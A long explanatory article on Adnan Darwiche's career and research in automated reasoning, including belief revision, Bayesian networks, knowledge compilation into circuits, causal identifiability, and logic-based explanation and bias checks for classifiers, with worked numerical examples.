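# Adnan Darwiche: career, research in automated reasoning, and views on AI

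## From Stanford and Rockwell to UCLA

Adnan Darwiche is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he directs the Automated Reasoning Group. He writes programs that draw conclusions from knowledge stated explicitly in logic or probabilities. His best-known work is on knowledge compilation, which translates such knowledge once into a form that programs can use to answer many questions quickly.

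Darwiche's publications go back to 1988. In December 2025 his entry in dblp, a large index of computer science papers, listed 45 journal articles and 145 conference papers. The earliest dates from his graduate studies at Stanford University, where he worked with Raymond Levitt and Barbara Hayes-Roth on OARPLAN, a program that planned construction projects. Each step in a plan combined an object, such as a column, with an action and the resources for that action. The program ordered the steps by how the parts of the building depend on one another, so that columns went up before the beams that rest on them.

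Darwiche earned a master's degree at Stanford in 1989 and a doctorate in 1993, although the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Adnan Darwiche* dates the thesis to 1992. Artificial intelligence was struggling in those years. He has recalled being dismayed in his Stanford classes at how much trouble AI researchers had with simple tasks that people perform routinely. He later came to believe that such crises help a science because they force people to think.

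### Formulas and networks

Most of Darwiche's work starts from one of two ways of writing knowledge down. One is the Boolean formula, which joins variables that are either true or false with "and", "or" and "not". A desk lamp, for example, can be described with four variables, which represent whether the power is on, the bulb works, the switch is up and the lamp shines. The formula is that the lamp shines if and only if the power is on and the bulb works and the switch is up. Four variables allow sixteen combinations of true and false, and the formula holds in eight of them. Someone who sees the switch up and the lamp dark can rule out all but three of those eight, and in each of the three the power is off, the bulb is dead, or both.

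Crossing out combinations is easy when there are only sixteen, but every new variable doubles the list, which passes a billion at thirty variables. Deciding whether any combination satisfies a formula is the classic NP-complete problem, one of a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. Good programs usually skip most of the list, but on the hardest formulas their running time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

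A Bayesian network also represents likelihoods. It is a graph with one node for each variable and arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of one complete situation. Suppose the power is on with probability 0.99 and the bulb works with probability 0.95. If the switch is up, the probability that the lamp stays dark is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595. Cases with a dead bulb account for 0.05 of that, so the probability that the bulb is dead when the lamp is dark is 0.05 / 0.0595, or about 84%.

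The network's appeal is its small size. Thirty true-or-false variables, each with at most three arrows pointing to it, need no more than 240 table entries, while a full list of situations would need over a billion. Computing the probability of one variable is harder, because it is in principle a sum over all the combinations of the others. Better algorithms use the shape of the graph to avoid most of this sum. The computation they need grows exponentially with treewidth, a rough measure of how far the graph is from a simple tree, so densely connected networks remain hard. In 1996 Cecil Huang and Darwiche published a step-by-step guide to programming a standard algorithm of this kind.

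### Belief without numbers

An engineer may know exactly what causes what in a machine without knowing the probabilities. Darwiche's thesis, *A Symbolic Generalization of Probability Theory*, and the paper of the same name that he and Matthew Ginsberg presented at the AAAI conference in 1992 both address this problem. They asked which features of probability make it useful, and concluded that the numbers are not essential.

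In their scheme, a state of belief gives every sentence a degree of support, and logically equivalent sentences get the same degree. The degrees can be anything, as long as there are two operations for working with them. If A and B are mutually exclusive, the first operation combines their degrees of support into the support for "A or B". The second rescales support once A turns out to be true. Ordinary probability is one of several instances of this scheme.

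| Measure of belief | Degrees | "A or B", if A and B exclude each other | B, after learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 to 1 | Sum of the two | "A and B" divided by A |
| Possibility | 0 to 1 | Larger of the two | "A and B" divided by A |
| Ranks of surprise | 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to infinity | Smaller of the two | "A and B" minus A |
| Plain logic | Possible or impossible | Possible if either is | Possible if "A and B" is |

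Familiar patterns of good reasoning still hold after the change. For example, if a hypothesis implies some result, seeing that result never makes the hypothesis less credible, whichever row of the table supplies the degrees. Darwiche also used sentences as degrees. In another 1992 paper, he described causal networks whose tables hold "objections", the conditions under which a cause would fail to produce its effect. He suggested that people find it more natural to supply objections than probabilities.

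Replacing probabilities with surprise ranks loses some information. A hundred separate ways for a machine to fail, each with rank 2, together still have rank 2, whereas a hundred small probabilities add up. In 1994 Darwiche and Moisés Goldszmidt tested how much this matters. They took a Bayesian network for diagnosing faults, translated its probabilities into ranks, and compared how the two versions ordered the likely faults. In this one example, the orders agreed as long as the translation kept all the causal relations of the original. They also identified network structures on which the two methods must disagree.

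### Changing one's mind more than once

Darwiche used ranks of surprise again in his work with Judea Pearl, the UCLA computer scientist who did most to establish Bayesian networks. They studied belief revision, the theory of how a rational person should respond to information that contradicts their beliefs. The standard theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, handles a single revision well but places very few constraints on the next one.

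Suppose you believe that your keys are in your coat. Failing that you would guess the desk, then the car, then the garden. You learn that the coat is empty, so you now believe the keys are in the desk. Next you turn out both the coat and the desk and find nothing. The sensible conclusion is the car. Yet the 1985 theory allows you to jump to the garden, because it fixes what you believe after the first discovery and leaves open what has become of your fallback guesses. Darwiche and Pearl argued that a theory of revision has to protect the fallbacks as well. They presented their proposal in 1994 and published the full version, *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, in 1997. It has four postulates:

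- If the later news implies the earlier news, you should end up believing what the later news alone would have led you to believe.
- The same holds if the later news contradicts the earlier news.
- If the later news alone would have led you to believe the earlier news, then you should still believe the earlier news after receiving both in order.
- If the later news alone would not have led you to reject the earlier news, then receiving both in order should not lead you to reject it either.

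The search for the keys falls under the first postulate on the list, since "neither coat nor desk" implies "not the coat". Darwiche and Pearl also gave a recipe that satisfies all four postulates. It starts by ranking each possibility by how surprising it would be: coat 0, desk 1, car 2, garden 3. When news arrives, the possibilities that agree with it all drop by the same amount, until the best of them reaches 0, and all the others rise by 1. After the coat turns out to be empty, the ranks are desk 0, car 1, coat 1 and garden 2. Ruling out both the coat and the desk next would put the car first, but ruling out only the desk would leave the coat tied with the car, even though you have already looked in the coat. The postulates permit this because they preserve the order of the fallbacks but do not require anyone to retain old evidence.

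The postulate about contradictory news is the hardest to accept. Say you know nothing about the shops in your street, and a neighbour tells you that the bakery and the chemist are both open. Then you see that the bakery is shut. Because this contradicts what the neighbour said, the postulate requires you to believe only what you would have learned from seeing the shut bakery alone. You lose your belief that the chemist is open, though most people would keep it. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann also showed in 1994 that the postulate was inconsistent with the standard theory. In the 1997 version, Darwiche and Pearl loosened the standard theory to allow it. Revision now acts on a person's whole state of mind, including fallbacks, so two people with the same beliefs but different fallbacks can respond differently to the same news.

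### Rockwell

By the mid-1990s Darwiche was at the Rockwell Science Center, an industrial research laboratory. Linköping University's *Darwiche, Adnan* lists the papers he kept on a Rockwell server around 1996, most of which are about diagnosing faults in devices or running Bayesian networks efficiently.

He used Boolean formulas for diagnosis. One formula describes how a device behaves when its parts work, with an extra variable for the health of each part. Combined with the observations, the formula implies a sentence about only the health of the parts. For the dark lamp, the sentence is "the power has failed or the bulb has failed". Any set of broken parts consistent with this sentence is a possible diagnosis, and a program can then pick the preferred ones, such as those with the fewest broken parts.

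A large device can have exponentially many diagnoses, which makes listing them all impractical. In *Model-Based Diagnosis using Structured System Descriptions* (1998), Darwiche instead represented them with the health sentence itself, written as a compact formula of "and", "or" and "not". He proved that when the device's wiring diagram has no loops, a program can compute such a sentence in time proportional to the size of the device, and the sentence's length is at most proportional to that size. When there are loops, the sentence's size and computation time depend on how interconnected the wiring is, much as they do for Bayesian networks. Once the sentence is computed, a program can find the preferred diagnoses in time proportional to its length. Darwiche's later work on knowledge compilation grew out of sentences like these.

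A Bayesian network that monitors a machine may have to run on a small processor inside it, with little room for inference software. In papers from 1996 and 1997, Darwiche and Gregory Provan divided the work between two computers. A large computer first runs an ordinary inference algorithm with symbols in place of the observations and records every addition and multiplication in a graph. They called this graph a query DAG, where DAG stands for "directed acyclic graph", a graph whose arrows never form a loop. The small processor stores only the graph. To answer a question, it replaces the symbols with ones and zeros and does the arithmetic.

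For the lamp with its switch up, the graph amounts to two expressions:

- bulb dead: 0.05 × *dark*
- bulb working: 0.95 × (0.99 × *lit* + 0.01 × *dark*)

Each symbol is 1 if the observations allow that state of the lamp and 0 if they exclude it. For a dark lamp, the expressions equal 0.05 and 0.0095, which gives the 84% calculated earlier. With no observation, both symbols are 1 and the expressions equal the original 0.05 and 0.95.

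Evaluating a query DAG takes time proportional to its size. Building it takes about as much computation as running the inference algorithm used to generate it, so the exponential part of the work still has to be done, but only once and on a bigger machine. If the network is too densely connected, the graph will be too big for the device. Darwiche and Provan also found that simplifying the finished graph, for example by deleting multiplications by zero, had the same effect as several complicated optimizations that other researchers had built into their inference algorithms.

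### UCLA

By the time the diagnosis paper came out in 1998, Darwiche had left Rockwell for the mathematics department of the American University of Beirut. He joined UCLA in 1999, where his Automated Reasoning Group works on logical and probabilistic reasoning and their uses in machine learning. His entry in the user-edited database Academic Tree, *Adnan Darwiche*, lists five doctoral students: Hei Chan and Jinbo Huang (2005), Mark Chavira (2007), and Arthur Choi and Knot Pipatsrisawat (2010). Huang and Chavira worked mainly on compilation. Choi stayed on as a researcher and became Darwiche's most frequent co-author. He says in *Arthur Choi* that he moved to Kennesaw State University in 2021.

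With Chan, Darwiche studied what happens when the numbers in a Bayesian network are slightly wrong. They defined a distance between two probability distributions. For every complete situation, they divided the new probability by the old one. They then divided the largest of these ratios by the smallest and took the logarithm. If the distance is *d*, the odds of any event, given any evidence, change by at most a factor of *e* to the power *d*. If the true probability that the lamp's bulb works is 0.90 and not 0.95, the ratios are 2 for a dead bulb and about 0.95 for a working one, so no odds can change by more than a factor of 2.11. The odds of a dead bulb, given a dark lamp, change by exactly that factor, which takes the probability from 84% to 92%, so the bound is as tight as possible. An engineer can use it to find out which numbers to measure carefully.

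Pipatsrisawat worked with Darwiche on SAT solvers, the programs that decide whether a Boolean formula can be true. Modern solvers guess values, and when a guess leads to a contradiction they record a new rule that prevents the same mistake. Logicians had long known a more general method of proof, called resolution, and it was unclear whether the solvers were as powerful. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche proved that they are. A solver that restarts often enough and makes the right guesses can find proofs at most polynomially longer than the shortest resolution proofs, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose those guesses.

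Darwiche also edited the proceedings of the 2002 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, held in Edmonton, with Nir Friedman. By 2007 he was associate editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) under Toby Walsh, according to JAIR's *Volume 29 MastHead*. JAIR's *Volume 34 MastHead* lists him as editor-in-chief. He had that post by early 2009, since the next volume covers May to August 2009, according to dblp's *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR), Volume 35*. JAIR's *Volume 39 MastHead* still lists him as editor-in-chief, and at three volumes a year, that volume dates from late 2010. In 2016 he edited the papers of Beyond NP, an AAAI workshop on problems harder than deciding whether a formula can be true.

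Cambridge University Press published his 548-page textbook, *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, in 2009. He has also received UCLA's Lockheed Martin Excellence in Teaching Award, according to *Adnan Darwiche*, a short biography from the Swedish research network ELLIIT, though the biography doesn't date the award.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected him a fellow in 2007 for developing and applying "both probabilistic and logical methods in automated reasoning". He is also a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), in the same class as Tim Finin, whose election UMBC (2018) announced that December.

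On 1 November 2017 Darwiche became chair of UCLA's computer science department for a five-year term, succeeding Mario Gerla. In *Computer science department appoints new chair*, a report in the student newspaper, Nakahara wrote that Darwiche's tasks were to enlarge the department and work more closely with other parts of the university, including the medical school. Nakahara also credited him with a product configurator, a program that lets customers put together their own car on a manufacturer's website. The program must stop customers from ordering a car that the factory cannot build. The factory's rules (this roof excludes that aerial, this engine requires that gearbox) make up a Boolean formula, and after every click the program must work out which remaining options still appear in at least one car that satisfies the formula. Each check can be hard when the formula is large, but the customer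 expects an immediate answer.

The magazine *Communications of the ACM* put Darwiche's essay on deep learning on its cover when he was a year into the job, as UCLA Samueli's *Whereto AI?* (2018) reported.

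## Compiling knowledge into circuits

Knowledge compilation suits problems such as car configuration, where the rules stay the same for months while customers' choices raise thousands of questions about them every day. A compiler first translates the formula that encodes the rules into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The translation can be slow, but it happens only once. Afterwards, each question of a chosen kind can be answered in time proportional to the circuit's size. The health sentences that Darwiche computed for faulty devices at Rockwell were an early example of this approach.

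Any formula can already be seen as a circuit, so translating it helps only if the new circuit has useful structure. Two properties matter most in Darwiche's work. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each "and" gate share no variables. It is deterministic if at most one input of each "or" gate can be true at a time. In both cases, "not" applies only to single variables.

### What the two properties make easy

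Decomposability makes it easy to check whether a formula can be true. A program works upwards from the variables, treating an "or" gate as able to be true if any of its inputs can, and an "and" gate if all of its inputs can. The rule for "and" can fail for ordinary formulas because inputs that share a variable may conflict. For example, "A" and "not A" can each be true, but "A and not A" cannot. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs of an "and" gate share no variables, so the program can satisfy each one separately.

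Counting the assignments that make a formula true also requires determinism. The formula "(A and B) or C", for example, is decomposable but not deterministic, because both inputs of its "or" gate are true when A, B and C all are. Of the eight possible assignments, "A and B" is true in two and C is true in four. Adding these gives six, which counts one assignment twice.

A compiler can fix this by splitting on C. The formula is true when C is true and reduces to "A and B" when C is false. The result is "C or (not C and A and B)", which has both properties. The two inputs of the "or" gate now cannot both be true, so the count is 4 + 1 = 5.

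The same circuit can also compute probabilities. Suppose A, B and C are independent and have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying at the "and" gate and adding at the "or" gate gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.28. This is weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all the assignments that make a formula true. If A is later found to be false, its weight drops to 0 and the same circuit gives 0.1.

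Plain counting is the special case in which every weight is 1. The input C mentions neither A nor B, so the program would count it as one assignment instead of four. In *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, Darwiche (2022) describes a remedy he calls smoothness. The compiler adds always-true gates such as "A or not A" until all inputs of an "or" gate mention the same variables, which takes at most quadratic time. Adding these gates does not change the probability above, because the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1.

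### From a Bayesian network to a circuit

Suppose 30% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. This is a Bayesian network with one arrow, from the disease to the test. There are four complete situations, and Darwiche's method writes them as a polynomial:

0.27 × *sick* × *positive* + 0.03 × *sick* × *negative* + 0.14 × *healthy* × *positive* + 0.56 × *healthy* × *negative*

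Each word in italics is set to 0 if the observations rule it out and to 1 otherwise, as in the query DAGs of the 1990s. After a positive test, *negative* is 0 and the other three are 1, so the polynomial equals 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, the chance of a positive test. Setting *healthy* to 0 as well leaves 0.27, the chance of having the disease and testing positive. The chance of disease given a positive test is therefore 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%.

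The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a compiler has to factor the polynomial. Here the factored form is:

0.3 × *sick* × (0.9 × *positive* + 0.1 × *negative*) + 0.7 × *healthy* × (0.2 × *positive* + 0.8 × *negative*)

Drawn as a diagram, this is an arithmetic circuit, with additions and multiplications in place of "or" and "and". The new idea was to differentiate it, which Darwiche set out in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2003. An earlier version, posted online as *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), shows that the derivatives are themselves answers to useful questions. After a positive test, some of them are:

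| Derivative with respect to | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *sick* | 0.27 | Chance of being sick and testing positive |
| *healthy* | 0.14 | Chance of being healthy and testing positive |
| *negative* | 0.59 | Chance of the evidence if the test had been negative instead |
| The false-positive rate (0.2) | 0.7 | Change in the chance of a positive test per unit of change in this rate |

The last row means that cutting the false-positive rate from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower the chance of a positive test by 0.07. An engineer can also work backwards and find that the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 4% for a positive test to mean a 90% chance of disease.

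One pass up the circuit and one pass down compute all the first derivatives in time proportional to the circuit's size. Simple inference algorithms had to run again for each variable's probability, while more elaborate ones avoided the repetition but were harder to program. *A Differential Semantics of Lazy AR Propagation* (2012) extended Darwiche's interpretation to another inference algorithm.

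### The compilation map

Decomposable and deterministic circuits are two of many possible targets for a compiler. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002; online version 2011), Darwiche and Pierre Marquis, of the Université d'Artois in France, compared more than a dozen. They ranked the types of circuit by how compact they can be, and recorded which questions each can be used to answer in polynomial time and which operations, such as joining two circuits with "and", each supports.

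The easier a circuit is to use, the larger it tends to be. Decomposable circuits are very compact. Adding determinism makes counting possible, but for some formulas it makes even the smallest circuit exponentially larger. Ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), a standard tool for checking computer hardware, are more restricted because they test one variable at a time, always in the same order. This restriction lets a program easily join two OBDDs that use the same order, or check whether they represent equivalent formulas. The most extreme form is a list of all the assignments that make the formula true, which is easy to use but often far too long to be practical.

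Darwiche and Marquis advise engineers to list the questions and operations they need, then choose the most compact type of circuit that supports them all. The choice may change during a project. A configurator that only checks customers' orders can use a compact circuit, but engineers who keep adding rules may prefer one that is easy to combine with others.

In 2011 Darwiche introduced the sentential decision diagram (SDD), a type of circuit between these extremes. An OBDD branches on whether a single variable is true, while an SDD can branch on whole sentences, as long as exactly one of them is true in every case. For "(A and B) or C", it can branch on "A and B". If that sentence is true, so is the formula; otherwise the formula depends on C. With the earlier probabilities, the formula's probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, as before.

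A tree that repeatedly divides the variables into two groups determines which sentences an SDD may branch on. If one group in every division is a single variable, the SDD is an OBDD. Darwiche cites formulas for which SDDs with other trees are exponentially smaller than OBDDs. With a suitable tree, SDDs can also be used to answer harder questions that involve two groups of variables, such as whether most settings of one group leave the formula true under most settings of the other.

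### How large the circuits get

Compilation is useless if the circuit is too large to build. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that no method can compile every formula into a reasonably small form that makes even basic logical questions easy to answer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The practical question is which formulas and networks can be compiled into small enough circuits.

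Networks with low treewidth compile into small circuits, just as they suit ordinary inference algorithms. Networks with high treewidth can too. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if any of thirty sensors trips. A full probability table for the alarm has over a billion rows, and any algorithm that uses only the graph has to allow for all of them. But the rule is short, so a circuit can test the first sensor, go on to the second only if the first hasn't tripped, and so on, using about thirty small steps.

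The Ace compiler can save work by exploiting zeros and repeated numbers in a Bayesian network's probability tables. It first rewrites the network as a Boolean formula with weights, so that finding a probability becomes weighted model counting. Zeros become logical rules that exclude whole groups of situations. Ace then compiles the formula into a decomposable, deterministic and smooth circuit, and replaces "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition.

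Darwiche (2022) reports in *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* that compiled circuits have made exact inference practical on networks with treewidths in the hundreds. At a treewidth of 100, a standard algorithm would need a table with more than 10³⁰ entries, even if every variable had only two values. He also cites a comparison of at least a dozen inference algorithms in which circuit-based methods were among the most efficient. These successes depend on regularities in the networks' tables, and a compiler has far fewer to exploit in a dense network whose tables contain arbitrary numbers.

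Engineers have also tried Darwiche's approach to diagnosis on real equipment. He, Ole Mengshoel, Mark Chavira and others published a paper in 2008 on finding faults in the electrical power systems of spacecraft and aircraft, followed by a longer case study in 2010.

Darwiche's compiler for Boolean formulas, c2d, no longer leads the field. In 2017 Jean-Marie Lagniez and Marquis introduced a rival, D4, which was faster than c2d and produced smaller circuits in many of their tests.

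Other researchers avoid compilation by learning a circuit directly from data. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) describes ordinary probabilistic networks as often easy to write down but "hard to run". A learned circuit is easy to run from the start because the learning program builds in properties such as decomposability, but this limits the program to circuits with those properties.

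Some learned circuits are not deterministic, which can make them exponentially smaller. They still compute probabilities correctly, but they lose a quick way to find the most likely complete situation. In a deterministic circuit, this can be done by replacing each addition with "take the larger". Without determinism, the weight of one situation may be split between several branches. In an example from Darwiche, the heaviest situation has a weight of 78, split into 15 and 63, so the shortcut returns 63. The problem went unnoticed in some early papers on learned circuits that used the shortcut.

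### Causal questions

A patient has a 30% chance of being sick, or 66% after testing positive. If someone forges the positive result, the chance stays at 30%, because changing a piece of paper does not change anyone's health. Judea Pearl's theory of causality treats the genuine result as an observation and the forgery as an intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes.

A circuit can handle both. To evaluate the forgery, a program sets all four numbers in the test's table to 1, so that the result no longer depends on the disease. It then evaluates the circuit for *sick* and *positive*, which gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. This takes no longer than answering an ordinary question.

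Researchers usually have to estimate the tables from data, and the data may omit some variables entirely. Many different tables may then fit equally well. A causal effect is identifiable if all the models that fit the graph and the data imply the same value for it. If they imply different values, more data on the same variables cannot determine the effect. Darwiche therefore limits his method to identifiable effects. Once a separate test has shown that an effect is identifiable, a program can fit any one set of tables and use the circuit to compute the effect. He noted that the fitting step needed more study, especially with limited data.

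Causal models also pose a problem for compilers like Ace, which can exploit the numbers in a model's tables only if those numbers are known. Researchers may know only that a variable's causes completely determine its value, not how they do so. Darwiche found that this is enough to shrink the circuit. The variable's table must contain only zeros and ones, so multiplying it by itself changes nothing, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. A compiler can therefore put copies of the table in different parts of the calculation and handle the variable separately in each, without carrying it from one part to another.

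The savings can be very large. In one family of graphs, two hidden causes each affect their own group of *n* variables, and every pair with one variable from each group has a joint effect. With *n* = 100, the graph has 10,202 variables and a treewidth of 101. Darwiche proved that the new method reduces the relevant width to 2 for every *n*, so the circuit grows only in proportion to the number of variables. He chose this family to show how large the gap can be, so it doesn't indicate typical savings.

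The method requires a causal graph. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) traces the causal use of circuits to Darwiche's 2003 work, but describes the exact causal interpretation of circuits learned from data as an open problem.

### Making more effects identifiable

Knowing that one variable determines another can also make an effect identifiable. Suppose researchers want to know whether owning a car raises a teenager's risk of injury. The minimum driving age affects both car ownership and injuries, but the data record each teenager's country and not the driving age. The graph alone allows the driving age to vary within a country, which could distort any comparison, so the effect is not identifiable. But the law sets one driving age for each country. Researchers who know this can compare owners with non-owners in the same country and then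 average over countries, without knowing the driving ages themselves.

In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), Chen and Darwiche developed a general method for such cases. It removes the determined variable from the graph and draws arrows from its causes directly to its effects. Under certain conditions, researchers can then apply a standard identifiability test to the smaller graph. They may also be able to leave some determined variables out of their data, which helps when these are expensive or intrusive to measure. However, the extra knowledge makes no new effects identifiable if every determined variable has at least one hidden direct cause.

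Identifiability normally covers every treatment and every outcome at once, which can be more than anyone needs. For example, if some streets have speed-limit signs, a council may want to know how many accidents it would prevent by putting signs on the rest. It can compare the predicted accident rate with the current one, without knowing what would happen if it took all the signs down. In *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* (October 2025), Chen and Darwiche studied when such a narrow question can be answered even though the general one cannot.

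The main example is a company in which experience, job level and education affect pay. Age affects experience and job level, and education also affects job level, but the data record neither age nor education. The company ignores education when it sets entry-level pay. The problem is to work out what share of employees would have entry-level jobs with low pay if everyone had at least ten years' experience.

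In this model, experience does not affect job level, so the share of entry-level jobs would stay the same. Suppose that share is 40%, and 30% of the entry-level employees who already have ten years' experience are on low pay. Then 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of employees would be in entry-level jobs on low pay. The effect is identifiable for entry-level jobs but not for senior jobs, where education does affect pay. Senior employees with long experience may have a different mix of degrees from senior employees in general, and the difference cannot be determined from the data.

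Chen and Darwiche proved that, with only a graph and ordinary data, either every such narrow question is identifiable or none is. Knowing the company's pay rule as well makes some of them identifiable but not others. Knowing which values a variable can take can also help. For example, if one rule removes the distortion for short flights and another removes it for long flights, an effect on delays may become identifiable once researchers know that every flight is either short or long.

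They tested their algorithms on random graphs with 6 to 50 variables, using 200 graphs of each size. The more special rules they added, the more often a narrow question was identifiable when the general one was not. For graphs with 50 two-valued variables, the number of such cases rose from 4 to 16 out of 200. For general questions, their program identified about as many effects as an earlier program, DOSEARCH, which reached its five-minute time limit on most graphs with 15 or more variables.

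Random graphs do not show how often such rules occur in real research, and the method takes the rules as given. Any effect that the full algorithm identifies is guaranteed to be identifiable under those rules, but the faster version used in the tests can miss some identifiable effects. The paper, Chen and Darwiche (2026), appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

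## Explaining and verifying machine-learning systems

For causal questions, Darwiche compiled models that people had written down. He and his students have also compiled classifiers, which map the features of a case to a decision such as yes or no. They first did so in 2003, but most of this work dates from 2018 or later. Many classifiers are learned from data and compute with numbers, but if every feature has two values, a yes-or-no classifier is equivalent to a Boolean formula that is true in exactly the cases that get a yes. Once a compiler has found a circuit for this formula, logic can be used to answer questions about the classifier's decisions.

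### From probabilities to a formula

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses university admissions as an example. Its classifier starts from a 30% chance of admission and adjusts it for four features: work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam and being a first-time applicant. It admits anyone whose adjusted chance is 50% or more. An applicant with work experience and good grades who failed the exam and has applied before has a 91% chance.

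Checking all sixteen kinds of applicant shows that the arithmetic is equivalent to a short rule. Work experience and good grades together are enough. Otherwise, the applicant must be applying for the first time, have passed the exam, and have either work experience or good grades.

With many features, nobody can list every case. In 2003, Hei Chan and Darwiche published a method for compiling classifiers of the same simple type, naive Bayes, without doing so. In a 2023 tutorial, *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche illustrates it with a classifier that uses three tests to diagnose pregnancy and gives a positive diagnosis when the probability is 90% or more. The compiler branches on one test at a time. If the first test is positive and the second negative, the probability is 94.8%; with those results reversed, it is 92.4%. The third test leads to the same decisions in both branches, so the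 compiler merges them.

The result is a decision diagram like the OBDDs described earlier. For *n* yes-or-no features, its size is at worst proportional to 2 to the power *n*/2 and can be much smaller. Shih and his co-authors extended the method to tree-shaped Bayesian networks and later to networks of any shape. They also proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every classifier.

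The 2018 paper began Darwiche's sustained work on explanation and introduced two ways to explain a decision. A minimum-cardinality explanation of a yes is the smallest set of the case's positive features that would still produce a yes if all its other features were negative. A prime-implicant explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, with no value that can be dropped without losing that guarantee. For an admitted applicant with all four positive features, the only minimum-cardinality explanation is work experience and good grades. The same applicant has three prime-implicant explanations: that pair; work experience, first application and exam; and good grades, first application and exam.

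Minimum-cardinality and prime-implicant explanations can differ a lot in length. Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from sixteen votes, with 91% accuracy, into a diagram with 630 nodes. For one Republican, a minimum-cardinality explanation consisted of three yes votes, on a freeze in physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. Each of the 30 prime-implicant explanations, which guarantee the prediction whatever the other votes were, needed at least nine votes. The three-vote explanation is shorter because it assumes that the other thirteen votes were all no.

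### Sufficient, complete and necessary reasons

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) named prime-implicant explanations "sufficient reasons". For example, if a classifier has the formula "(A and B) or C" and all three features are true, the sufficient reasons for its "yes" decision are {A, B} and {C}. The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or", which here gives the classifier's own formula. If only C is false, the complete reason is "A and B".

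A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, which makes it impractical to list them. Darwiche and Hirth showed how to compute the complete reason as a circuit instead, in time proportional to the size of the classifier's circuit. The previous section compiled this formula into "C or (not C and A and B)". The method has two steps:

- At each "or" gate that branches on a variable, add an input that requires both branches to hold. If C is true, nothing more is needed, and if C is false, "A and B" is needed, so the new input is "A and B".
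- Replace everything that is untrue of the case with "false". Here this removes the input that contains "not C".

This leaves "C or (A and B)". Without the first step, only C would remain and the reason {A, B} would be lost.

In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth used "necessary reason" for a decision's sufficient reason when it had only one. By that definition, the case with all three features true has no necessary reason. Darwiche and Ji's *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) redefined the term as a smallest set of feature values that can reverse the decision if they change together, which other researchers call a contrastive explanation. Such a change has to break every sufficient reason. In the example, it must remove C and either A or B, so the necessary reasons are {A, C} and {B, C}.

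A decision's robustness is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse it. With yes-or-no features, this equals the size of the shortest necessary reason. The table gives the reasons for all eight cases. When the decision is no, the reasons listed are features that are false.

| True features | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons | Robustness | Can changing C alone reverse it? |
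|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes | {A, B}, {C} | {A, C}, {B, C} | 2 | No |
| A and B | Yes | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | 1 | No |
| C and at most one other (three cases) | Yes | {C} | {C} | 1 | Yes |
| A | No | {B, C} | {B}, {C} | 1 | Yes |
| B | No | {A, C} | {A}, {C} | 1 | Yes |
| None | No | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C}, {A, B} | 1 | Yes |

The average robustness is 9/8. Darwiche and Ji also found that the shortest necessary reasons are much easier to compute than the shortest sufficient ones. For a decision tree, a program can list all the shortest necessary reasons quickly, but finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard.

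### Bias

Suppose C is a protected feature, one that should not affect the decision, such as ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features can reverse it. They proved that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. The decision on the case with all three features true is therefore unbiased, since the sufficient reason {A, B} doesn't contain C.

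The other sufficient reason, {C}, still proves that the classifier is biased on other cases. Because {C} is a smallest set, dropping C would lose the guarantee. So there must be cases in which changing C alone changes the decision, and the last column of the table shows six of them.

Darwiche and Hirth describe an admissions classifier that accepts an applicant called Robin for five sufficient reasons. Three of these include the fact that Robin comes from a rich town and two do not, so the decision is unbiased but the classifier is biased. Another applicant, Scott, differs from Robin only in having applied before. All four sufficient reasons for accepting him include the rich town, and the classifier would reject him if he did not come from one.

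An auditor can thus sometimes prove that a classifier is unfair from a single fair decision. But a decision that shows no sign of bias does not prove that the classifier is fair. In the second row of the table, the only sufficient reason is {A, B}, which does not reveal the bias. The test also depends on someone marking the right features as protected. A classifier that ignores ethnicity but uses postcodes will pass unless postcodes are protected too.

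### Features with more than two values

Age and weight are not yes-or-no variables, but a decision tree compares each with only a few cut-offs, so a compiler can replace each with a small set of ranges. In an example from the 2023 tutorial, a tree divides age at 18 and 40, and body mass index (BMI) at 25, 27 and 30. It gives a yes to a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28. The only sufficient reason for this decision is that the patient is at least 40 and has a BMI between 27 and 30, which merely repeats the patient's ranges.

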